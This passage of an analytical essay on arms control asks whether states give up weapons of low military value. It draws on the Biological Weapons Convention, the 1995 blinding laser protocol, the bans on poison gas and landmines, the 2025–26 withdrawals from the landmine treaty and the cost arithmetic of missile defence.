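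Suspicion may also have motivated the Soviets. Wampler writes that they came to suspect that the United States had never stopped. They had some reason to, since a retired American general, J. H. Rothschild, had claimed in 1964 that the West could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union. American defensive research also left room for work on offensive uses, which Nixon's order permitted where defence required it. The discovery of the CIA's stock may have added to the distrust, but it cannot have prompted the creation of Biopreparat, which already existed when the Senate hearings took place. If suspicion was the main motive, the two countries were closer to Jervis's stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors at American laboratories might have reassured Moscow.

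Whatever the motive, cheating carried little risk without inspections. About 15 years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. By the condition in the previous section, a government that values next year at nine-tenths of this year will cheat for 15 years if the weapon's sole-possession value is more than about a quarter of the yearly loss it faces afterwards. Even a weapon of modest value meets that condition. The actual deterrent was weaker still. Moscow risked embarrassment and sanctions but not an American biological arsenal, because the United States had given up its weapons regardless of what others did and did not rebuild them after it learned that Moscow had cheated.

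Unverified renunciation sometimes holds. Britain had ended its offensive programme in the 1950s without a treaty, and the United States destroyed its military stocks with no foreign inspector present. These governments kept their word because they had little wish to break it. An unverified promise does not stop a government that wants the weapon, so both explanations are needed. Military value determined which governments were tempted to break their promise, and the one that was tempted could go ahead because nobody was verifying compliance.

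The Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence that rivals can agree to give up a weapon together, though it is often counted as the great success of disarmament by treaty. The United States had already ended its program, and the Soviet Union signed but never ended its own. This fits the military-value claim quite well if the Soviet Union is counted as a state that prized the weapon and kept it, whatever it signed. Counting it that way carries some risk of circular reasoning, because the best evidence that Moscow prized biological weapons is that it built so many of them. Still, large and sustained spending is better evidence of value than a decision about whether to sign.

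Regis judged Nixon's renunciation naive because of the Soviet violation. Tucker thinks this too harsh, arguing that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not made them illegitimate by giving up its own. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that a ban may restrain states with a mild interest in a weapon even if it fails to restrain a state with a strong one.

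### Accusations and talks up to late 2026

In the 1990s the parties tried to repair the convention by negotiating a protocol on monitoring and compliance. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign it. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that the protocol would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States was thus unwilling to accept these risks to verify a ban on weapons it did not want.

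In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the convention. Both governments deny it. The accusations rest on intelligence. The convention has 189 parties but still lacks an independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), so it has no inspectors who could confirm or refute the accusations.

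Since the end of 2022, a working group of the parties has been looking for ways to strengthen the convention. Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 session, the second-to-last before a review conference in 2027. Delegates made progress on a body to review new science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and know-how, because some states want access to them for peaceful purposes and others want to be free to withhold them. After the session, delegates had five negotiating days left to finish their report.

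The job of any future inspectorate is growing. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and risks that AI makes possible.

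## Blinding lasers and other bans on weapons few armies wanted

In October 1995, delegates in Vienna agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, which almost no army had fielded. The ban became the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. Campaigners cite it as proof that states can stop a weapon before anyone uses it. A less hopeful explanation, based on the military-value claim, is that the lasers were never worth much to the armies that gave them up.

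### What the protocol forbids and allows

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. The ban covers the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires them to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with their other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200.

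The ban still allows armies to use lasers that measure the range to a target or guide a bomb to it, as well as dazzlers, which blind people only for a short time. It also allows lasers that burn people to death, which Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls an apparent anomaly. Allowing them is hard to explain if the ban's only aim was to reduce suffering.

States may also make and store blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was at the talks as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that ten states wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol is therefore strictly a limitation, like the Geneva Protocol on gas, although governments have mostly treated it as a renunciation.

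The most disputed part of the protocol is its treatment of optical equipment. A laser aimed at a pair of binoculars leaves the glass intact and blinds the person looking through them. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concluded that the protocol, read literally, protects only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck disagrees, arguing that blinding someone in this way is deliberate and so can't count as incidental.

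### How the Pentagon came to accept a ban

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973. When it tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol. Michael Matheson of the State Department said the difficulties it would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

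Two portable weapons then drew attention to the subject. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised it as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser mounted on an M-16 rifle that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The army described it as a weapon against enemy optics.

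The ICRC had already sent governments and the press a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In May 1995 the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding.

On 31 August the Pentagon awarded a contract for the first fifty LCMS weapons. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that he had chosen the words "unenhanced vision" to protect the LCMS, since a soldier looking through a gunsight has enhanced vision. Much of Perry's wording went into Article 1. Yet on 5 October,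 eight days before the conference formally adopted the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme. The Pentagon could probably have defended the weapon as lawful under the protocol, which American diplomats had helped to write.

### Whether the lasers had much value to begin with

Evidence from before the decision is mixed on how much the American military wanted these weapons. According to Arkin, the Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons by 1992. But the United States had by some estimates spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding any system. Prototypes of two laser weapons went to the Gulf War in 1991, but nobody used them. In Somalia in early 1995, the commander on the scene, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, refused to let his troops dazzle people with their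 experimental lasers. The planned purchase of some 2,500 LCMS weapons would have cost about $275 million, roughly a thousandth of one year's American defence budget.

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the new policy by saying that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. That seems inconsistent with the requirements of 1992, although the services had generally described their lasers as weapons against optics rather than eyes. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and judged the weapons' military utility to be very limited. In a war between tank armies, guided weapons could already do most of what lasers could do. Guerrillas had few electronic sights, so lasers used against them would probably have targeted their eyes. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but Watts reached a similar view. A laser beam does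 not drop or drift in the wind, but because it travels in a straight line, it can hit only people whom other direct-fire weapons could also reach.

The sole-possession value of these weapons was therefore probably small, but it was not zero. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, army manager John Gresham blames the end of the LCMS on the public stigma of laser weapons. If he is right, public pressure removed a weapon the army had just paid for, which fits the weak form of the military-value claim better than the strong one. A defender of the strong form could answer that a weapon worth a thousandth of a year's budget still counts as low in value.

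Fear of enemies having blinding lasers also mattered. American officials in the 1980s had worried about Soviet blinding weapons, and one called the likely effect on morale "horrendous". The ICRC told the Vienna conference that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. (An LCMS would have cost $85,000 to $100,000.) Its experts had estimated in 1991 that rich countries would have such weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* claims that this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. There is some support for this in the Pentagon's explanation for cancelling the LCMS, which mentioned a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Blinding lasers may thus have been mutually cancelling as well as low in value.

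Much less is known about how other governments rated blinding lasers. An American intelligence report of 1996 described Russia as the world leader in these weapons, yet Russia was among the first dozen countries to speak in favour of a ban. Russia may have given up a weapon it wanted, although it promised only not to use or transfer the lasers, and nobody would inspect its laboratories.

### What the permitted lasers contributed

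Crootof, like Scharre and Lamberth, points to dazzlers as the substitute for blinding lasers, but the timing makes it doubtful that they explain why states agreed to the ban in 1995. Crootof's example is the dazzlers that American troops used in Iraq, years after the ban. At the time of the Vienna conference, some ophthalmologists and laser specialists thought it impossible to build a laser that could blind only temporarily. A beam that dazzles at one distance will cause lasting damage at a shorter one. The substitutes armies certainly had in 1995 were rifles, artillery and guided weapons.

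In Vienna, delegates argued most over lasers not designed to blind. In his statement, Perry called lasers "absolutely vital" for detecting targets, measuring range and aiming weapons. Britain warned that an early draft would force it to restrict its ordinary lasers and so make its other weapons less accurate. France wanted to keep using lasers to detect optical instruments. The final text satisfied all of them because it exempted the lasers that armies valued and banned only those of little use.

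Because its ban is so narrow, the protocol is weaker evidence for the military-value claim than it first appears. Almost any technology has some part that armies don't need, and skilled drafters can usually find it, so the success of a narrow ban is little evidence of whether states would have accepted a wider one. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would undoubtedly have had military value, and they attribute the restraint partly to the narrowness of the prohibition.

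Dazzlers probably did more to make the ban easy to live with than to bring it about, and they also made it harder to tell which lasers were banned. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes but appeared to be modifying some of the same weapons, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. The group feared these would be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". The protocol has no inspectors who could settle the question, and an Austrian proposal that parties at least consult each other about compliance lapsed for lack of time.

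Still, the ban seems to have held for its first two decades. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Watts counted 104 parties that year, and the United Nations has since listed 109. More recent disputes have involved lasers that may fall outside the ban. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser, which China denied. In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of pointing lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft. Neither incident was a clear breach, since Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, but both show how much hostile use of lasers the protocol does not ban.

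### The argument over autonomous weapons

In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch urged CCW members to ban fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argued that the laser protocol had stopped a weapon on the verge of production without harming related technology. Armies went on developing laser-guided weapons, and surgeons came to use lasers routinely to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

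Crootof replied that urgency does not make states willing. She checked autonomous weapons against twelve conditions drawn from her own work and Watts's, and found that only one, the engagement of civil society, clearly favoured a ban. States had known precisely what a blinding laser could do, but they could not agree on what separated "fully" autonomous weapons from systems already in service. Autonomous weapons were also uniquely effective where a person could not survive or react fast enough. A breach would be very hard to identify, because an observer cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a ban unlikely in the near future, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

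Crootof has the stronger argument about how likely a ban is. Human Rights Watch is right that states can agree to one before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but that alone doesn't mean the ban will hold. The 1899 ban on gas shells also came before their use, and it collapsed in the First World War. Even the lasers had seen some use. British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq. The difference was that no army had come to depend on them.

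### Antarctica, space, the seabed and the weather

Four earlier treaties closed off places or methods of war that armed forces had barely begun to exploit.

| Treaty | What the parties gave up | Earlier plans or use |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | All military use of Antarctica | Naval exercises, but no serious plan to base weapons there |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and any weapon on the moon | American and Soviet studies, and Soviet tests of a missile that flew part of an orbit |
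| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Weapons of mass destruction on the sea floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | No weapon close to deployment |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1976) | Hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | American cloud seeding during the Vietnam War |

Scharre and Lamberth observe that bans on putting weapons in new places have succeeded only where the military value was low and the line was clear. Antarctica had little military value because it is far from anything a missile based there might hit. The seabed also had little value as a missile site, because a submarine can carry the same missiles and keep moving. The Soviet Union proposed to demilitarise the sea floor completely, but the United States refused because it relied on sensors there to track submarines. The treaty bans the missiles but allows the sensors, much as the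 laser protocol bans blinding weapons but allows rangefinders.

American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos from 1967 to 1972 to try to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, so Scharre and Lamberth's further claim that armed forces never developed weapons to modify the environment is too strong. The United States renounced hostile use of the environment in 1972, but the later convention forbids only effects above a certain scale, and a government could argue that a few weeks of extra rain are too minor to count.

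States gave up very little in these treaties, which makes them easy cases for the military-value claim. A promise can be enough to reassure both sides, as in Jervis's stag hunt. Only the treaties on Antarctica and space gave parties a right to visit each other's installations.

The military value of weapons in orbit may now be changing. Orbital bombs had little appeal in 1967 because ground-based missiles were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The Soviet Union still kept the version it wanted, a missile whose warhead would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the United States did not treat this as a breach. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit and use against satellites, on which American forces depend heavily. Russia denied this and that April vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on states not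 to develop such weapons.

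## Poison gas and landmines, banned despite some battlefield use

Poison gas and anti-personnel landmines are harder cases for the military-value claim than blinding lasers or orbital bombs, which armies had barely tried when governments agreed to restrain them. Armies had used both gas and landmines on a huge scale before most of the world banned them, and some still use them.

### Gas from the ban of 1899 to the end of the First World War

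The Hague peace conference of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. A few weeks into the First World War, French troops threw tear gas grenades, which had no effect because the gas dispersed in the open. In October 1914 German gunners fired 3,000 projectiles filled with a chemical irritant at British troops, again without effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but the gas liquefied in the cold.

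On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The survivors fled, but the Germans failed to exploit the gap this left, partly because their infantry hesitated to walk into the gas.

Germany responded to Allied protests by arguing that the ban covered only projectiles and that it had used canisters. This defence was weak because Germany had already fired gas shells twice. A few months later Britain released chlorine at Loos, and some of it blew back over British troops. Both sides were soon firing gas shells in open violation of the Hague rules. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1 per cent of the dead, because few soldiers with protective gear died of it.

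Nobody knew in 1915 that gas would achieve so little. Commanders were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had carried false reports of a French gas shell. In terms of the two-state game, Germany acted on a high estimate of A, the gain from having the weapon alone, and on fear of L, the loss from going without it.

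### Why gas stayed in storage in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. Many states joined on condition that the ban would lapse if an enemy broke it, so for them it was in effect a promise not to use gas first. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, did not use it in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had no gas.

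The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, that modern armies gave up gas because it works less well than the other weapons they could fire. A mask and protective suit cost roughly $500 per soldier, less than a rifle, and make most of an enemy's gas useless, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also hinders the army that uses it. Modern armies try to win by moving faster than the enemy can react, and ground soaked in mustard gas slows the attacker too.

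British records support only part of this. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. Scharre and Lamberth report that the British thought explosives would work better against troops landing on the beaches, but General Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces in 1940, later wrote that he had intended to spray the beaches with mustard gas. Britain evidently saw some value in gas when it expected to lose without it. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They advised against it because they expected Germany to retaliate and did not think gas would be decisive.

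That advice reflected both the poor value of gas and the fear of reprisal, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the main restraint on armies in wartime. Devereaux gives reprisal less weight. The warring states were already killing civilians on a vast scale, and he finds it hard to believe that Stalin would have held back a war-winning weapon with the German army outside Moscow. But this shows only that Stalin did not expect gas to win the war. A modest threat is enough to deter a government from using a weapon if it expects only a modest gain. By 1939 the expected gain from gas was small, and the risks included gas attacks on one's own cities.

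A clear rule also helped restrain the use of gas. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but their rules allowed attacks on military targets near towns. In August 1940 German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth follow Schelling in thinking that "no gas" was easier to keep because neither side had to guess how much gas was too much. Commanders could also keep gas under central control, while bombers were in use every night. If this is right, the simpler rule partly explains why gas was restrained and city bombing was not, even though leaders expected the enemy to retaliate in kind against either.

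Norms are another explanation. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that poor performance can't fully explain why armies abandoned gas, since armies usually keep improving a disappointing new weapon until it works. In his account, stigma discouraged them from improving gas, and their lack of preparation then made it look less useful. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) puts more weight on military culture, an army's settled beliefs about how to fight. The German army, built around rapid movement, had little interest in gas. Legro's account is close to Devereaux's, except that Legro thinks an army might dislike gas out of habit even where it would have been useful.

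The war against Japan is the best evidence for a norm against using gas. Japan could do little to retaliate against an American gas attack, and its soldiers fought from caves and bunkers that explosives often could not reach. The United States did not use gas on the island of Iwo Jima in early 1945, although no civilians were present and it lost nearly 7,000 men taking the island. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. Germany had not yet surrendered and could in theory have retaliated in Europe, so fear of reprisal cannot be entirely ruled out as a reason for the restraint. American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan, but the war ended before anyone had to decide.

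### The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993

The United States and the Soviet Union kept large stocks of gas during the Cold War. According to Devereaux, both sides searched for a use for it for a long time and concluded that either conventional weapons would be enough or they would escalate to nuclear ones. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would give up using gas, even in retaliation, once a treaty banning it took effect.

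The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it requires parties to destroy their existing weapons under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By 2022 parties had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, which brought the total to about 72,000 tonnes. That figure excludes any stocks that parties hid. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 did not come from a declared stock.

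Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth, offered gas as an exception to the military-value claim, but Devereaux's comparison with other treaties weakens that exception. The United States, Russia, China and India have refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, yet all four joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and those with declared stocks destroyed them. Governments responding only to stigma would presumably have made some concessions on mines too. For these states, gas added little military value because they already had high explosives, precision weapons and nuclear arms.

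Poorer states gave up more by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, as they did with the ban on biological weapons. Inspections made this easier to accept because they give each party more confidence that its neighbours have complied. Even so, Egypt and North Korea have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but never ratified it.

### Gas in Syria and Ukraine

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people, many of them civilians, with the nerve agent sarin in the suburbs of Damascus. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* claims that President Bashar al-Assad was close to defeat and that the attack stopped a rebel advance. If so, gas had military value to him. The claim is probably too strong, since rebels held parts of those suburbs until 2018.

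Devereaux's explanation can account for the attack. Assad's army was short of men and modern munitions and was dropping barrels of explosives and scrap metal from aircraft, so gas was more useful to it by comparison. His opponents and the civilians around them had no masks. The fear-of-reprisal explanation fits equally well, because the rebels had no gas to use in return, so the Syrian case doesn't show which explanation matters more. In Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), the journalist Zach Dorfman describes the same pattern across a century of cases. He says that gas disappeared from wars between great powers, while weaker peoples became more likely to suffer it.

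The norm did not stop Assad from using poison gas, but it affected what happened next. Faced with a threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the CWC and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. His forces later used chlorine, which is easier to deny because it has civilian uses, and used sarin again in 2017.

In Ukraine, the US State Department accused Russia in May 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread, and Ukraine counted about 9,000 attacks. OPCW laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples from the front, without saying who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine. (The CWC lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a weapon in war.)

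According to Ukrainian accounts, Russian forces usually drop a gas grenade from a drone into a dugout, then use explosives against the soldiers who come out. This is some evidence against the view that modern armies have no use for gas, although it fits Devereaux's reasoning about static fronts. Ukraine has no chemical arsenal, so Russia need not fear chemical retaliation. Still, nobody has shown that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield. If Russia has refrained, stigma may be one reason, but its commanders may also doubt that nerve agents would gain them much, or fear that using them would bring Ukraine more Western help.

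### What the landmine and cluster munition treaties ban

Parties to the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa treaty, promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they may not join with reservations (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person is present, nearby or touching it. Armies may keep anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that kills anyone who tries to move them.

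Before the ban, another protocol to the CCW, the treaty that covers blinding lasers, required armies to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s, Scharre and Lamberth report, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban at a CCW conference in 1995, and the CCW can act only by consensus. Canada and a coalition of campaigners therefore started separate talks, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997.

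Negotiating outside the CCW left out most of the armies that valued mines highly. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas did not join the treaty. American officials said they needed mines to defend South Korea. But a 1996 study by a retired British brigadier, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. Although the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, many officers endorsed the study. Devereaux observes that support for the treaty collapses among states that expect to fight a conventional war soon.

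The convention achieved a good deal among its members. By late 2025, 94 states had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Restraint also spread to some states outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States had for decades produced no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

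The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 came about in the same way. A cluster munition scatters bomblets over an area, and often 5 to 15 per cent of them fail to explode and remain a danger to civilians. The drafters exempted weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy, seeks out a single target and can disable itself. Australia had insisted on an exemption that would let it keep an anti-tank shell. The major military powers again did not join.

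### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. Its government said it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which is not a party and uses cluster munitions in Ukraine. That month ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention, because the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their armed forces to be free to choose their weapons. Finland followed in April.

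A party can leave the Mine Ban Convention six months after giving notice. The table combines the notice dates in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) with plans reported since.

| State | Notice given | Exit took effect | Plans reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Allows others to move mines across its territory |
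| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | May buy mines with EU funds |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine on production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers |

The Finnish and Polish figures come from the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also talked about exporting mines to allies.

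Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the convention does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. According to Babel's *Estonia lifts ban on transporting anti-personnel mines*, the foreign ministry argued that the convention limited Ukraine's right to defend itself, and that Russia's massive use of mines since 2022 had given the aggressor an advantage. In December 2025, the other parties replied that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some that it 3D-prints and drops from drones.

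The United States also changed its position. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would let commanders use mines anywhere in the world, as long as the mines deactivate themselves after a time.

By late 2026 the convention had 162 parties. The five withdrawals were the first in its history, but the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon had joined since the start of 2025.

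### Whether the exits bear out the military-value claim

The five states left the treaty after they came to see more military value in mines, as the claim predicts. Mines had changed little since 1997, but the chance of needing them had grown. Russia had never joined, so its neighbours had always been giving up a weapon that a potential enemy kept. They could accept this in the 1990s because the loss seemed small when nobody expected an invasion, but after 2022 it seemed much larger.

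Mines are also useful to a country that expects to defend its own land, even if its enemy has them too, because minefields slow an invader either way. Military planners in Estonia or Poland could therefore want mines even after Russia had them. According to the claim, states will not renounce weapons with this kind of value.

The governments that rated mines highly in 2025 were also justifying their decision to leave the convention banning them. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, says that nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal to show that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Whole belts of obstacles had slowed them, and the convention permits most of what goes into such a belt, including anti-vehicle mines. Militaries usually answer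 that anti-personnel mines keep enemy engineers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines. Ploszka may be right about the mines' actual value, but governments act on the value they perceive, and Poland's plan to order almost 15 million suggests that it sincerely believes the mines are useful.

Finland fits the strong form of the claim less well. Its army had long argued that it needed mines for the border with Russia, and Finland did not join the convention until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines and set aside money for substitutes. For more than a decade, pressure from other members and a quieter border outweighed the military value that Finnish officers had claimed for mines. This is some evidence for the weak form, though Finland reversed its renunciation once the threat returned.

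Most of the 162 parties have no use for mines, so their staying reveals little. Norway's decision to stay is more informative, because it has a land border with Russia and considered the same war. But Norway had hosted the talks that produced the convention's text, so leaving would have done it more political damage. Its border is also short and remote, and its army may need mines less than Finland's does. Greece and Turkey, old rivals, joined on the same day in 2003, which suggests that each cared what the other did. Greece has still not destroyed all of its stock. Lebanon joined during a conflict, but mines laid on its soil have probably done it more harm than its army could expect to do to anyone else with them.

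Fear of reprisal restrains the use of mines much less than the use of gas. A country that gasses its enemy's troops can expect gas in return, but Russian mines laid in Russia pose little threat to Poland. The mine ban therefore depended more on stigma, reinforced by most members' view that mines had little military value. When five members decided that this value was no longer low, the others could do little except record their "regret" in the final report of their December 2025 meeting.

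## Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Many American officials in the 1960s thought the other side could cancel out missile defences by adding warheads, whereas a minefield slows an invader even if he has mines of his own. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years and is probably the best test of whether states will restrain a weapon because each side can cancel out the other's gain from it.

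### How a defence leads to more warheads

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back after an enemy has struck first, so even a thin missile defence can look like part of a plan for a first strike. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds a defence that can stop 150. If the state launched all its warheads, 850 would still get through. But if the rival struck first and destroyed all but 200 of them, only 50 could get through in reply.

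A state facing a missile defence has to guess how well the defence will work and how far it will grow. New missiles take years to build, so the state can't safely wait to find out. It orders more warheads early, assuming the defence will work as well as its makers hope. If the defence turns out worse, the extra warheads are still there. The defending state then faces a larger arsenal and has a reason to add interceptors or more warheads of its own. In a crisis, both sides also have more reason to fire first, since a defence works best against a force that has already been hit.

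In the two-state game, the head start k is here the time a rival needs to add warheads, since it does not have to build a defence of its own. (The Soviet defence around Moscow was one reason the United States began putting several warheads on each missile.)

### What it costs to stop one more warhead

If each interceptor has a chance p of destroying its target and the shots are independent, n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. A defender who wants at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping a warhead needs the smallest n for which this probability is 0.05 or less. A defender who cannot tell decoys from warheads has to fire n interceptors at each decoy as well.

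The prices in this example are illustrative. An interceptor costs $10 million, an added warhead, including its share of the missile, also costs $10 million, and a decoy costs $0.5 million.

| p | Decoys with each warhead | Interceptors needed | Attacker pays | Defender pays | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | $10 million | $50 million | 5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | $10 million | $20 million | 2 to 1 |
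| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | $12 million | $100 million | 8.3 to 1 |

If each interceptor has a 0.8 probability (p) of destroying a warhead and there are no decoys, the defender spends less than the attacker only if an interceptor costs less than half as much as a warhead. This calculation overstates the defence's effectiveness because it assumes that shots are independent, when a failed radar would make them all miss. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, made this kind of cost comparison official in 1985, when he said that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than overcoming the addition.

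The ratio matters less when a rich country faces a poor one, because the rich country may be willing to spend five times as much. It also matters less when a defender only wants to protect missile silos, because he needs only part of his force to survive and can let some warheads through. Defending silos also does little to protect his cities from retaliation, so it gives a rival less reason to add warheads.

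### The terms of 1972 and the American site

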